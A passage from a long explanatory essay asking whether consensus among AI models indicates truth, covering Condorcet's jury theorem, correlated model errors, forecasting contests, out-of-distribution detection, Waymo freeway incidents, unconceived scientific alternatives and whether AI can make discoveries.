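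The other objection would still hold if every model gave the same answer every time. A survey that asked a huge number of breakfast cereal buyers how hot the surface of the sun is could be perfectly reproducible, but it would still measure what cereal buyers believe about the sun. Grimmelman and colleagues argue that nobody has yet shown that a model's text predictions correspond to how the relevant speakers understand a word. Polling more models might help with brittleness, but it can't show that this correspondence exists.

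But the comparison is a little unfair to the advocates, because the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", unlike the temperature of the sun, depends on how people use the word. A model trained on what people write has at least been trained on relevant evidence. Researchers could therefore measure the gap between text prediction and meaning by asking people, and Grimmelman and colleagues themselves compare the task to trademark surveys. Their argument is stronger for whole judicial opinions. Society accepts a judge's decision because the judge has worked from the sources to a conclusion. A persuasive opinion used to be some evidence of that work, but a machine can now produce one without doing it.

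### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than a single voter. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each voter independently picks the right one with probability p. The probability that at least five voters out of nine are right is

Σ C(9, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 9,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from nine. If p is 0.7, this comes to 0.90. Nine mediocre voters make one good one.

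The result depends on the word "independently". Suppose that with probability 0.6 all the voters copy a single answer, which is right 70 percent of the time, and otherwise they vote independently. The majority of nine is then right with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.78. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes things worse:

| Chance that the majority is right | 1 voter | 3 voters | 9 voters | 99 voters |
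|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each right 70% of the time, independent | 70% | 78% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| Each right 70% of the time, all copying with probability 0.6 | 70% | 73% | 78% | 82% |
| Each right 40% of the time, independent | 40% | 35% | 27% | 2% |

A majority vote among nine voters who sometimes copy is no more accurate than one among three who never copy. Adding more voters who sometimes copy cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 82 percent.

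Copying weakens the evidence from a unanimous vote even more. Suppose the two answers were equally likely beforehand and all nine voters choose the same one. If the voters are independent, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)⁹, or about 2,050 to 1. If they copy as above, the probability that all nine are right is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.7⁹ = 0.436, and the probability that all nine are wrong is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3⁹ = 0.180. A unanimous answer is then right 71 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a single voter's answer.

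Models that don't copy one another's answers may still not be independent, because the same questions may mislead all of them. Suppose four questions in five are straightforward, and each model gets these right 85 percent of the time. The fifth contains a trap, which each model avoids only 10 percent of the time. A single model scores 70 percent overall. If nine models vote independently on each question, the majority gets nearly all the straightforward ones right and nearly all the traps wrong, for a total of about 80 percent. A thousand models would score about the same.

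Estimates of quantities work the same way. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) explains that averaging cancels the independent part of forecasters' errors and keeps what they all know. How much error cancels depends on the particular crowd and has to be measured.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies from 2025. Kim and colleagues found that when different language models get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable and as their training becomes more similar. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain are harder to catch by asking another model.

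Models that make the same mistake can outvote a model that is right. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that answered a multiple-choice question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so on about 14 percent of them the vote failed even though some model had the right answer.

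That comparison slightly understates the usefulness of voting, because identifying the best model requires an answer key. Someone with 15 unfamiliar models and no key might still do better by taking the majority answer than by picking a model at random, but they could not tell from the votes which majority answers were wrong.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data made little difference to the models' correlations.

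A standard formula, which *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) traces to the statistician Leslie Kish, turns such correlations into an effective number of forecasters. If n equally good forecasters have errors that correlate at ρ, their average is worth that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three models at 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people at 0.2 are worth about 2.1. With unlimited numbers, the models would be worth 1.3 and the people 5.

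Some of this correlation is harmless. Two perfect forecasters would both give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads, so their errors would be identical on every toss. Any two good forecasters will have correlated errors for this reason. The comparison with people is also rough, because the figure for people comes from separate research. Still, someone who has asked one of these models gains little by asking the other two.

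#### Agreement about nothing

Models could make the same errors because they learned the same false claims, such as a myth that appears on thousands of web pages. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether models agree even when no answer is better than any other. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, showed each one to several models, and told the models to choose A, B, C or D.

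Some pairs of models agreed well beyond chance, with correlations of up to 0.35. The statistic already allows for each model's tendency to pick certain letters, so a shared tendency to pick C can't explain the result. The models were apparently reacting to the same features of the strings. Training data and shared designs may still be the ultimate cause, but the models weren't recalling facts, so this kind of agreement is evidence only about the models.

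### Polling many models

Engineers often have a model answer a question many times and take the most common answer. This works well in mathematics, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked whether it also works when no program can check the result. They used five open models, from 4 to 235 billion parameters, and four sets of yes-or-no questions: 100 on facts, 100 on common sense, 100 on events after the models' training, and 35 from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very hard test written by experts. Each model answered every question 25 times, so pooling all five gave 125 votes per question.

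None of the five ways of combining votes was consistently better than a single answer. On the factual questions, a majority of 25 answers raised one model from 74 to 80 percent and left another at 80. On the forecasting questions, every method did about as well as tossing a coin. On the exam, single answers were right between 10 and 28 percent of the time, depending on the model. That puts the models in the bottom row of the Condorcet table, where voting lowers accuracy. Making the models' answers more random barely helped, because the most common answer changed in only 2.9 percent of cases.

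The exam result looks worse than it is because the exam's makers discarded questions that leading models of the time could answer, so the remaining questions were bound to include some that mislead models. The experiment also used only 35 questions, and all five models were far behind the best ones of late 2026. It doesn't show that stronger models would do as badly, but it does show that a group of models can be confidently and almost unanimously wrong, without any sign of the error in their votes.

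#### Asking models what the others will answer

A vote can sometimes find the truth when the majority is wrong, if voters also predict how others will vote. The "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Suppose we ask people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and what share of people will say yes. Eighty percent wrongly say yes, and expect 95 percent to say the same. The other 20 percent know the capital is Harrisburg, but expect 80 percent to say yes because they know most people will get it wrong. The average prediction is 92 percent yes and 8 percent no. Since 20 percent actually say no, the rule picks "no", which is correct.

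The rule works only if a minority knows the answer and foresees the majority's mistake. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that crowds of models rarely contain such a minority, but their evidence on the hardest questions is contradictory. They report in the main text that the opposite of the rule's choice was right 80 percent of the time on the exam, while in the appendix they report that the rule brought large gains there.

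Liu's *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* gives a cleaner test. Bayesian Truth Serum is an older method that also asks voters to predict one another's answers. Liu had four language models judge 871 code-review items. Every version of the method, including the surprisingly popular rule, was about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote. But the truth serum lowered the calibration error, the gap between how confident the panel was and how often it was right, by 21 to 32 percent. So a user could use the models' predictions about one another to judge how much to trust an answer, but not to identify the correct one. Liu blames shared pretraining, which breaks the method's assumption that voters have separate information.

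#### When a jury of models works

Voting can work well when the models' mistakes differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) took 12 candidate answers to each problem from one strong model and chose among them by their agreement with a jury of other models. This beat the usual method of taking the strong model's most common answer on all seven benchmarks, and raised accuracy from 36.7 to 56.7 percent on the benchmark where it helped most. A formula based on the jurors' accuracy and the overlap in their errors predicted the jury's accuracy to within about 3 percentage points on average, with no adjustment for each benchmark.

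This fits the other results better than it first appears. On a yes-or-no question, any two models that are wrong must agree. The answer to a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so two models that go wrong for different reasons will seldom reach the same number. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that wrong answers were more scattered on AIME problems than on an easier set. When the most common answer overall was wrong, it made up 20 to 63 percent of all wrong answers on the AIME and 65 to 87 percent on the easier problems.

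Agreement between models is decent evidence that they are right when there are many possible wrong answers and no particular reason to favor one of them. It is weaker evidence on public controversies, which usually have two or three familiar positions and well-known mistakes that are attractive to make.

### Agreement with experts

Williams and Hausfather expect chatbots to follow expert opinion, and a large study has tested this in economics. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) gave 15 models 885 propositions that leading academic economists had voted on between 2011 and 2026. The models could strongly agree, agree, be uncertain, disagree or strongly disagree. The best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, matched the economists' most common vote 65 percent of the time, and the worst, Grok 4.1, matched it 45 percent of the time. Most of the answers that didn't match were only one step away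 on the scale.

The models did worse on propositions that divided the economists. Gürdal and Torul found that matches became less common after 2019, but about three-quarters of that decline disappeared when they accounted for the economists' disagreement and uncertainty. They conclude that models fail on contested questions, where the training data give no single signal.

Part of this is built into the measure. If 90 percent of economists choose "agree", an economist picked at random will match the most common vote 90 percent of the time. If the top choice gets only 40 percent, one picked at random will match it 40 percent of the time, even if economists are no worse at economics. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that their measure doesn't separate agreeing with the dominant view from being correct. To show that models are worse than economists on contested questions, a study would have to score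 both against what later happened.

Other results are harder to explain away. The models' average confidence rating was 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for the economists. On health, education and welfare, the models chose "agree" 72 percent of the time and the economists 40 percent. Thirteen of the 15 models agreed more with market-oriented economists than with those who favour intervention, which seems at odds with Burn-Murdoch's finding that most chatbots lean to the centre-left. A model's lean seems to depend a good deal on the questions and on who it is compared with.

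Gürdal and Torul also compared propositions from just before and just after two older models' training data ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors jumped after the cutoff, which is consistent with its earlier answers coming partly from the debate in its training data, but Claude 3 Haiku's did not. A model that only repeats published opinion can agree closely with experts on questions they have already discussed, but may not do so on new questions, for which people are most likely to want advice.

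### Checking forecasts against events

Forecasting contests avoid this circularity. A model gives a probability for an event that hasn't happened yet, and the organisers score the forecast once the outcome is known. The right answer can't be in the training data, and agreement among experts or models doesn't affect the score.

One common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose ten models all give 90 percent to each of a hundred events, and 60 of the events happen. The models agree perfectly, but their average score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. Someone who knew nothing about the events could have got a better score, 0.25, by answering 50 percent every time.

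AI systems have become very good by this kind of test. In September 2026 they took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

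This is much better evidence of accuracy than any amount of agreement. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' five open models forecast about as well as a coin toss, but we learn little about what strong forecasters can do by polling weak ones. The high correlations between models' errors are also consistent with accuracy, since a group of accurate models can still add little to one another.

The forecasting contests give mixed support to the claim that models are more objective than people. They are a good reason to prefer the best AI forecasts to those of most people, but not to those of professional forecasters, who tied with the AI. The contests also cover only questions that events will settle, usually soon and with little dispute about the result. No future event will settle what "landscaping" means in an insurance policy, or whether a tax is fair. Models may well agree about those questions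 too, but nobody has a comparable way to score their answers.

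## From familiar data to unknown unknowns

A forecasting contest can score a model only on questions someone has thought to ask. A model that has learned about reality should also handle cases unlike those in its training data, and it might come up with ideas missing from that data. Statisticians can promise a lot about familiar cases but very little about possibilities nobody has described.

### What a good test score guarantees

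Suppose engineers test a finished model on n new examples that played no part in its training. If each example is an independent draw from the data distribution, the model's error rate in the test will probably be close to its error rate on all future draws from that distribution. By an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, the probability that the two rates differ by more than ε is at most

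2 exp(−2nε²).

With 10,000 test examples, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the rates are within 1.4 percentage points of each other. This bound holds for any model and any kind of data, so nobody needs to understand how the model works to use it.

The guarantee weakens when engineers use the same examples to choose between models, because one of many candidates may do well by luck. With N candidates, the bound becomes 2N exp(−2nε²). For a million candidates, the margin grows from 1.4 to 3.0 points. Training chooses among vastly more. A network with a billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, has so many possible settings that this bound is useless with fewer than about five billion examples. Large networks do much better on new data than the bound would suggest, and researchers still disagree about why. A fresh test set avoids this weakening because only the chosen model is tested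 on it.

All of this assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the test. Suppose a model is wrong on 2 percent of test examples, and after its release 10 percent of its inputs are of a kind the test didn't include. Its error rate could be anywhere from 1.8 to 11.8 percent. Adding a million test examples of the old kind would not narrow that range.

### Values, rare cases and missing questions

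Someone who surveys the moths in a wood with a light trap can be ignorant in several ways. She may not know what share of the moths are hawk-moths, but she knows what question she is asking, and more nights of trapping will bring her closer to the answer. She may also have missed a rare species that hasn't flown into the trap yet, but it probably will if she keeps trapping.

The problem is worse if the surveyor has never considered that two species might look the same, because the second species is then an unknown unknown to her. The common rustic and the lesser common rustic are so alike that experts usually have to dissect them to tell them apart. If she has one column for both, she will put every new specimen in that column, so more trapping will never reveal the mistake.

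AI models can be ignorant in the same ways. A language model's probabilities alone will not lead anyone to an idea nobody has had. The model gives some probability to every possible sentence, including one that states the idea, but that probability is tiny, and countless worthless sentences are about as probable.

### Estimating the unseen from the inside

The surveyor can estimate what share of the moths that come to her lamp belong to species she hasn't caught yet. If she has caught 1,000 moths and 30 species appear exactly once, the chance that the next moth belongs to a new species is about 30 in 1,000, or 3 percent. This is the Good-Turing rule, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

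This works because each of the 1,000 moths was equally likely to arrive last, provided that moths arrive independently from an unchanging population. A moth that arrived last would have been new to the survey only if no other moth in the box belonged to its species, which is true of 30 of the moths. The last moth therefore had about a 3 percent chance of being new.

In symbols, let pᵢ be the probability that a moth belongs to species i. The expected number of species seen exactly once among n moths is Σ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives

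Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is exactly the probability that the last moth belongs to a species absent from the first n − 1. The surveyor doesn't need to know how many species there are. If another 15 species appear exactly twice, the standard error of her estimate is only about 0.8 percentage points.

Good and George Toulmin showed in 1956 how to predict the number of new species in a second survey of the same length. Their estimate is the number of species seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. If the first four counts are 30, 15, 8 and 5, those terms give an estimate of 18 new species. If the second survey is much longer than the first, the terms grow instead of shrinking, which makes the estimate unreliable. Later methods work for longer surveys, but only up to a limit.

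The surveyor can't tell from the 3 percent what the new species looks like or whether it eats crops. The figure also applies only to this lamp in this wood. If she moves the trap to a heath, half of the first night's moths might be new. Burnet moths fly by day and hardly ever come to a lamp, so they barely affect the estimate even if the wood is full of them. And if she records two species in one column, the rule counts them as one.

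### Driverless cars and closed freeways

Engineers who build driverless cars worry a lot about rare cases. Waymo's cars have a strong record. The company calculates that over more than 270 million driverless miles, through June 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

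The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes in its own study of about 50 million miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. But the difference varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. The average would have misled someone who wanted to know about San Francisco, and it would have been even less useful to someone planning a service in a snowy city.

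On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

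These events are compatible with the safety record. Suppose a car meets a closed freeway once every 100,000 miles and mishandles half of these closures. In 270 million miles it would make 1,350 such mistakes, but if none ended in a collision, its crash rate would be unchanged. Waymo says nobody was hurt in the recent incidents and no cars collided. A fair comparison with human drivers would also require knowing how often people drive into closed lanes.

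Road closures are a known problem. Similar incidents in May had already led Waymo to pause its freeway service and make corrections, but Sataua reports that cars kept entering construction zones afterwards. So a rare case can be hard to fix even after engineers have identified it. Bryan Reimer of MIT's AgeLab adds that the software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the recorded miles may have been driven by a system that no longer exists.

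### Recognising an unfamiliar input

A self-driving car that cannot handle a road closure might still be safe if it detected that the situation was unfamiliar and stopped. Engineers call this kind of detection out-of-distribution detection, and it has mathematical limits.

Let p(x) be the probability of an input x under the familiar distribution and q(x) its probability under a new one. A detector can flag familiar inputs by mistake, and it can let new ones through. For any detector, the rates of these two errors must add up to at least

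Σ min(p(x), q(x)),

which measures how much the distributions overlap. In the weather film, warm and cold sunshine produce the same bright pixels. If a place that had only ever had warm sunshine turned cold, the overlap would be complete, and a detector that never raised a false alarm would miss every cold day.

If the distributions do not overlap, a perfect detector exists, but engineers have to find it without knowing what q will be. The detector must accept some inputs it has never seen, or it would reject every new photograph. The training data alone can't show which of those inputs are ordinary and which the first of a new kind. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues proved impossibility theorems about such difficulties, but also found conditions under which a detector can succeed.

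An obvious method is to flag any input to which the model gives a low probability, but for continuous measurements the result depends on which quantity is recorded. For example, a factory might make cubes with sides spread evenly between 1 and 3 centimetres. If inspectors record side length, all sizes have the same probability density. If they record volume, the largest cubes have a density nine times lower than the smallest, because the same difference in length makes a larger difference in volume when the cube is large. A detector could therefore flag the large cubes when it is given volumes but not when it is given lengths.

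Something similar happens with real images. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models to estimate the probability of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models gave the house numbers higher probabilities than the kind of pictures they were trained on.

A language model can also treat something new as a case of something old. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes how a classical Chinese language model answered questions about modern inventions. It explained Bitcoin in terms of Zhou dynasty ritual jades, and the internet in the language of Qing officials discussing manufacturing quotas. Its answers were fluent, so a reader who had never heard of Bitcoin would have had no sign that the explanation was wrong.

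### Theories that nobody had thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have a similar problem with theories. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he points out that they often accept a theory because it beats every rival they can think of, which is good reasoning only if the true theory is among the candidates. He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence equally well and that later scientists accepted. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

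One of Stanford's main examples is heredity. Charles Darwin supposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and form the same parts in the offspring. On this theory, a parent's body causes the child's features. Another possibility is that parent and child are alike because both grew from the same inherited material, which the parent merely passed on. Stanford argues that Darwin never got as far as rejecting this idea because he didn't grasp it, even when his cousin Francis Galton proposed something close to it.

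Laudan lists successful theories that were false, whereas Stanford's argument is about scientists' failure to think of rival theories. Stanford's argument therefore still has force when a theory is mature and has predicted something new, unless scientists have also become better at imagining rivals.

Setting aside some probability for "something else" does not solve the problem. Suppose scientists give theory A a probability of 60 percent and theory B 30 percent, and leave 10 percent for theories that nobody has thought of. They then get an experimental result that was 20 times as likely under A as under B. How much they should now believe A depends on how likely the result was under the missing theory:

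| Likelihood of the result under the missing theory | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|
| Same as under B | 97% |
| Same as under A | 84% |
| Ten times that under A | 37% |

Nobody can say which row applies, because nobody can calculate the predictions of a theory that does not exist yet.

Stanford's critics reply that science now employs far more people and explores far more ideas. Stanford answers that grants and peer review reward cautious work, so a larger community may not explore more widely. AI models could help, since they can propose thousands of hypotheses overnight. But if they all learned from the same literature, they may all miss the same theory, and their agreement that no other explanation is plausible would then add little evidence.

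### Going off the line

Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, describes geometrically what it means to go beyond existing data. Suppose someone has measured the height of a surface at only two points on a flat floor, (1, 0) and (3, 0). Estimating the height at (2, 0), halfway between them, is interpolation. Estimating it at (5, 0), further along the same line, is extrapolation. Estimating it at (2, 1), off to the side of the line, is what Ord calls hyperpolation.

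More formally, interpolation covers every weighted average of the data points, where the weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Extrapolation allows other weights, including negative ones, as long as they still add up to 1. With weights of −1 and 2, for example, the two points give (5, 0), but no weights give (2, 1).

People can sometimes make useful predictions about a direction in which they have no data. For example, the edge of the light that a shaded lamp throws on a wall can be a curve called a hyperbola. Someone who sees the curve may realise that it is a slice through a cone of light, and then predict where the light would fall on a sheet of paper held in the middle of the room.

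In numbers, suppose the measurements all come from the line y = 1 and fit the formula √(x² + 1) perfectly. Here are two surfaces that contain this curve:

| Surface | Formula | Height at (3, 1) | Height at (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | √(x² + y²) | 3.16 | 5 |
| Trough | √(x² + 1) | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The cone and the trough both fit every measurement, but they differ off the line. Ord prefers the cone because it is simpler. On the cone, the unexplained 1 in the formula is the square of the line's distance from the centre. If the real surface is a trough, this reasoning gives the wrong answer. Ord accepts that infinitely many surfaces would fit, and thinks the method is most promising when the whole is simpler than the slice.

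He adds that, with real data, the missing variable must have stayed constant. A chemist who measures how quickly a substance reacts at different concentrations can treat the results as a slice at one temperature only if the laboratory's temperature didn't change. Otherwise temperature may have caused some of the differences that the chemist attributes to concentration. To check for this, someone must first suspect that temperature matters.

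AI models often fail on inputs unlike their training data, which Ord suggests is partly a failure to hyperpolate. But some can turn a photograph into a short film, which is hyperpolation into time. They do it well because they trained on many films, with the first frame of each as the input. A new photograph doesn't show what happens next, but the way trains move and leaves fall is thoroughly familiar from the training data.

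### Do models only recombine what they were given?

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) shows that when data have many dimensions, a new example almost never lies between the old ones, unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The common criticism that AI models merely interpolate between their training examples is therefore false, taken literally.

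A model interpolates, in the strict sense, only when a new example lies between its training examples, which means the new example must at least fall within their range on every dimension. With 1,000 random training examples, it does so on any one dimension 99.8 percent of the time. A colour photograph 32 pixels square has 3,072 dimensions. If they were independent, a new photograph would fall within the range on all of them only about 0.2 percent of the time. This estimate is rough because real pixels are far from independent, but image models routinely recognise new photographs, so they must be doing more than interpolating in this sense.

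The claim that models only recombine existing ideas is harder to refute, partly because recombination can produce so much that is new. Ord remarks that one could explain Darwin's theory of evolution using only words from the King James Bible, although the theory goes well beyond the Bible's ideas. Evolution works by shuffling and altering sequences of four chemical letters. Mutation easily specifies a new organism, and the environment then determines whether it survives. Ord treats judging new ideas as a separate problem from producing them.

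#### An unexpected answer in mathematics

In 2024 Ord noted that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, had apparently produced no new results in mathematics or science. That is no longer true. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about multiplying two square matrices (tables of numbers), one of the most common operations in computing.

The usual method for matrices with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and by applying it repeatedly he reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. It cannot be less than 2, because the answer alone has n² entries. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. For a million rows,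 and ignoring constant factors, the difference is large:

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Usual method | 10¹⁸ |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2.371 | Best known by 2024 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 2.25 | Proved in 2026 | 3.2 × 10¹³ |
| 2 | Widely expected | 10¹² |

OpenAI released the method that reaches an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, in October. Several mathematicians then found their own proofs, and Shpilka (2026) wrote out the algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The November proof shows by contradiction that no method can do better. If one could, people could use it to compress certain networks of small calculations repeatedly, until the networks needed less computation than a minimum established by a separate proof. OpenAI also formalised the exponent in Lean, a language in which a computer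 can check proofs.

Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) had described researchers' opinions about exponent two as based on how they felt the world should be. A system that only repeated the prevailing view would have answered two. The proof is therefore strong evidence that AI can reach a true conclusion that most experts in the field did not expect.

It is weaker evidence about unknown unknowns. Mathematicians had been asking for the exponent for more than fifty years, so they knew which quantity they were looking for but were uncertain of its value. The new ideas are in the proof. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the orbit experiment, draws a similar distinction about an earlier AI result, the May 2026 disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style breakthrough?"; Zhang,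 2026) reports that he called the disproof a real conceptual advance because the AI had introduced small new abstractions, but thought the AI had still combined ideas from the mathematical literature. Most human mathematics would also fit that description.

Mathematics is also a special case because the answer follows from the definitions. Everything that determines the exponent was available before the model began, whereas the weather film lacks the temperature, and reasoning cannot recover it. A computer can also check a formal proof, so a model can make thousands of bad attempts as long as one is good. The value of checking became clear in October, when OpenAI withdrew three other manuscripts, none of them formalised, because of a sign error.

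Outside mathematics, a valid proof may leave the main question open. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians showed that Euclid's geometry and its curved alternatives are equally consistent, but no one could determine from this which of them describes the space around the Sun.

#### Models that know nothing after 1930

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models cannot make the kind of discovery that Albert Einstein made with general relativity, his theory of gravity. Zahavy accepts that a modern model could plausibly deduce the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but he considers it "structurally incapable" of finding the assumptions themselves. There were too few observations to infer them from data, and nobody could deduce them because they were the premises.

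This shows that Einstein needed more than deduction and generalising from many examples. Whether a language model can also do more than that is an empirical question, which Einstein's case doesn't settle. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested testing this by training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

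*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a current model to forget everything after 1911 does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question. A model asked to name the most promising puzzles in the physics of 1911 might choose well because it knows which ones led to discoveries. So several groups have trained models from scratch on old text.

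Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. Zhang reports that Hla described experimental findings to it, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which led towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the concept of light quanta, but it didn't develop the idea. It mostly failed, often imitating the style of old physics texts.

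A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, including the helicopter and Alan Turing's theoretical computer of 1936. They have not reported results for those inventions, but they have tested whether such models could write Python, a programming language from the 1990s, after seeing a few examples.

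The models had 100 attempts at each problem and solved a few, all with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, talkie saw a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model could also make a one-character change by luck in 100 attempts.

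Successes are also hard to trust because later knowledge leaks into the training text. A book from 1890 may have a modern introduction, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Despite a filter for anachronisms, talkie has learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. It measures how improbable a description of each event is under a model, and also tests whether the model can recall the event. Descriptions of events after the cutoff should be more improbable, and they broadly are, but an average could hide a few leaked pages about the discovery being tested.

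Failures are also weak evidence so far. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to discover general relativity, and these models are far less capable than the best ones of 2026. Talkie does worse on standard tests than a model of the same design trained on modern web pages, even when questions that would be unfair to someone from 1930 are excluded. Levine and colleagues attribute this partly to errors in the scanned text. In one experiment, learning from text transcribed by conventional software was only 30 percent as efficient as learning from text transcribed by people.

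The prompts also matter, because Hla chose the photoelectric effect and the lift knowing what they had led to. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained measurements and did not know which ones would overturn their theories.

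## Whether observation and experiment remain necessary

A model trained on everything physicists had written by 1911 would lack whatever nobody had measured by then. People who say observation is necessary could mean that all knowledge of the world starts from observation, that new knowledge requires observations beyond those already recorded, or that people have to make those observations themselves. Someone could accept that knowledge starts from observation and still think that existing records are enough, or that machines can make any further observations needed.

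Some observation is certainly necessary. A person in a sealed room could prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but couldn't work out whether it was raining outside. Rain and sunshine are both logically possible, so logic alone wouldn't be enough to tell which was true. A preference for simple theories wouldn't help either, because the simplest possible world has nothing in it. The serious disagreement is about how much observation a very intelligent reasoner would need.

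### The falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, argued in his 2008 story *That Alien Message* that very little observation would be enough. The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one every second, and each change carries one bit of a message. After about six weeks people have a grid of some four million bits, and the stars stop changing for ten years. By then two theories have survived: the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it encodes a set of cells that change by fixed rules, as in the Game of Life. A second grid then arrives, which fits the five-dimensional space and rules out the cells.

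Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information in his data. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the time it saw the third frame of a falling apple, though it might rank it below Newton's theory. He accepts that one bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and that a bit unrelated to some quantity carries no information about it. But he thinks these limits are far above anything people have achieved.

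The arithmetic supports his claim. Twenty yes-or-no answers can in principle single out one theory among a million, and one frame from a basic webcam contains more than seven million bits.

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replies that most of those bits are useless for the purpose. A photograph taken with the lens cap on contains no more information about the room if the camera has 400 megapixels. More frames of the apple soon stop helping too. A few are enough to suggest that it accelerates steadily, and the two-thousandth adds almost nothing.

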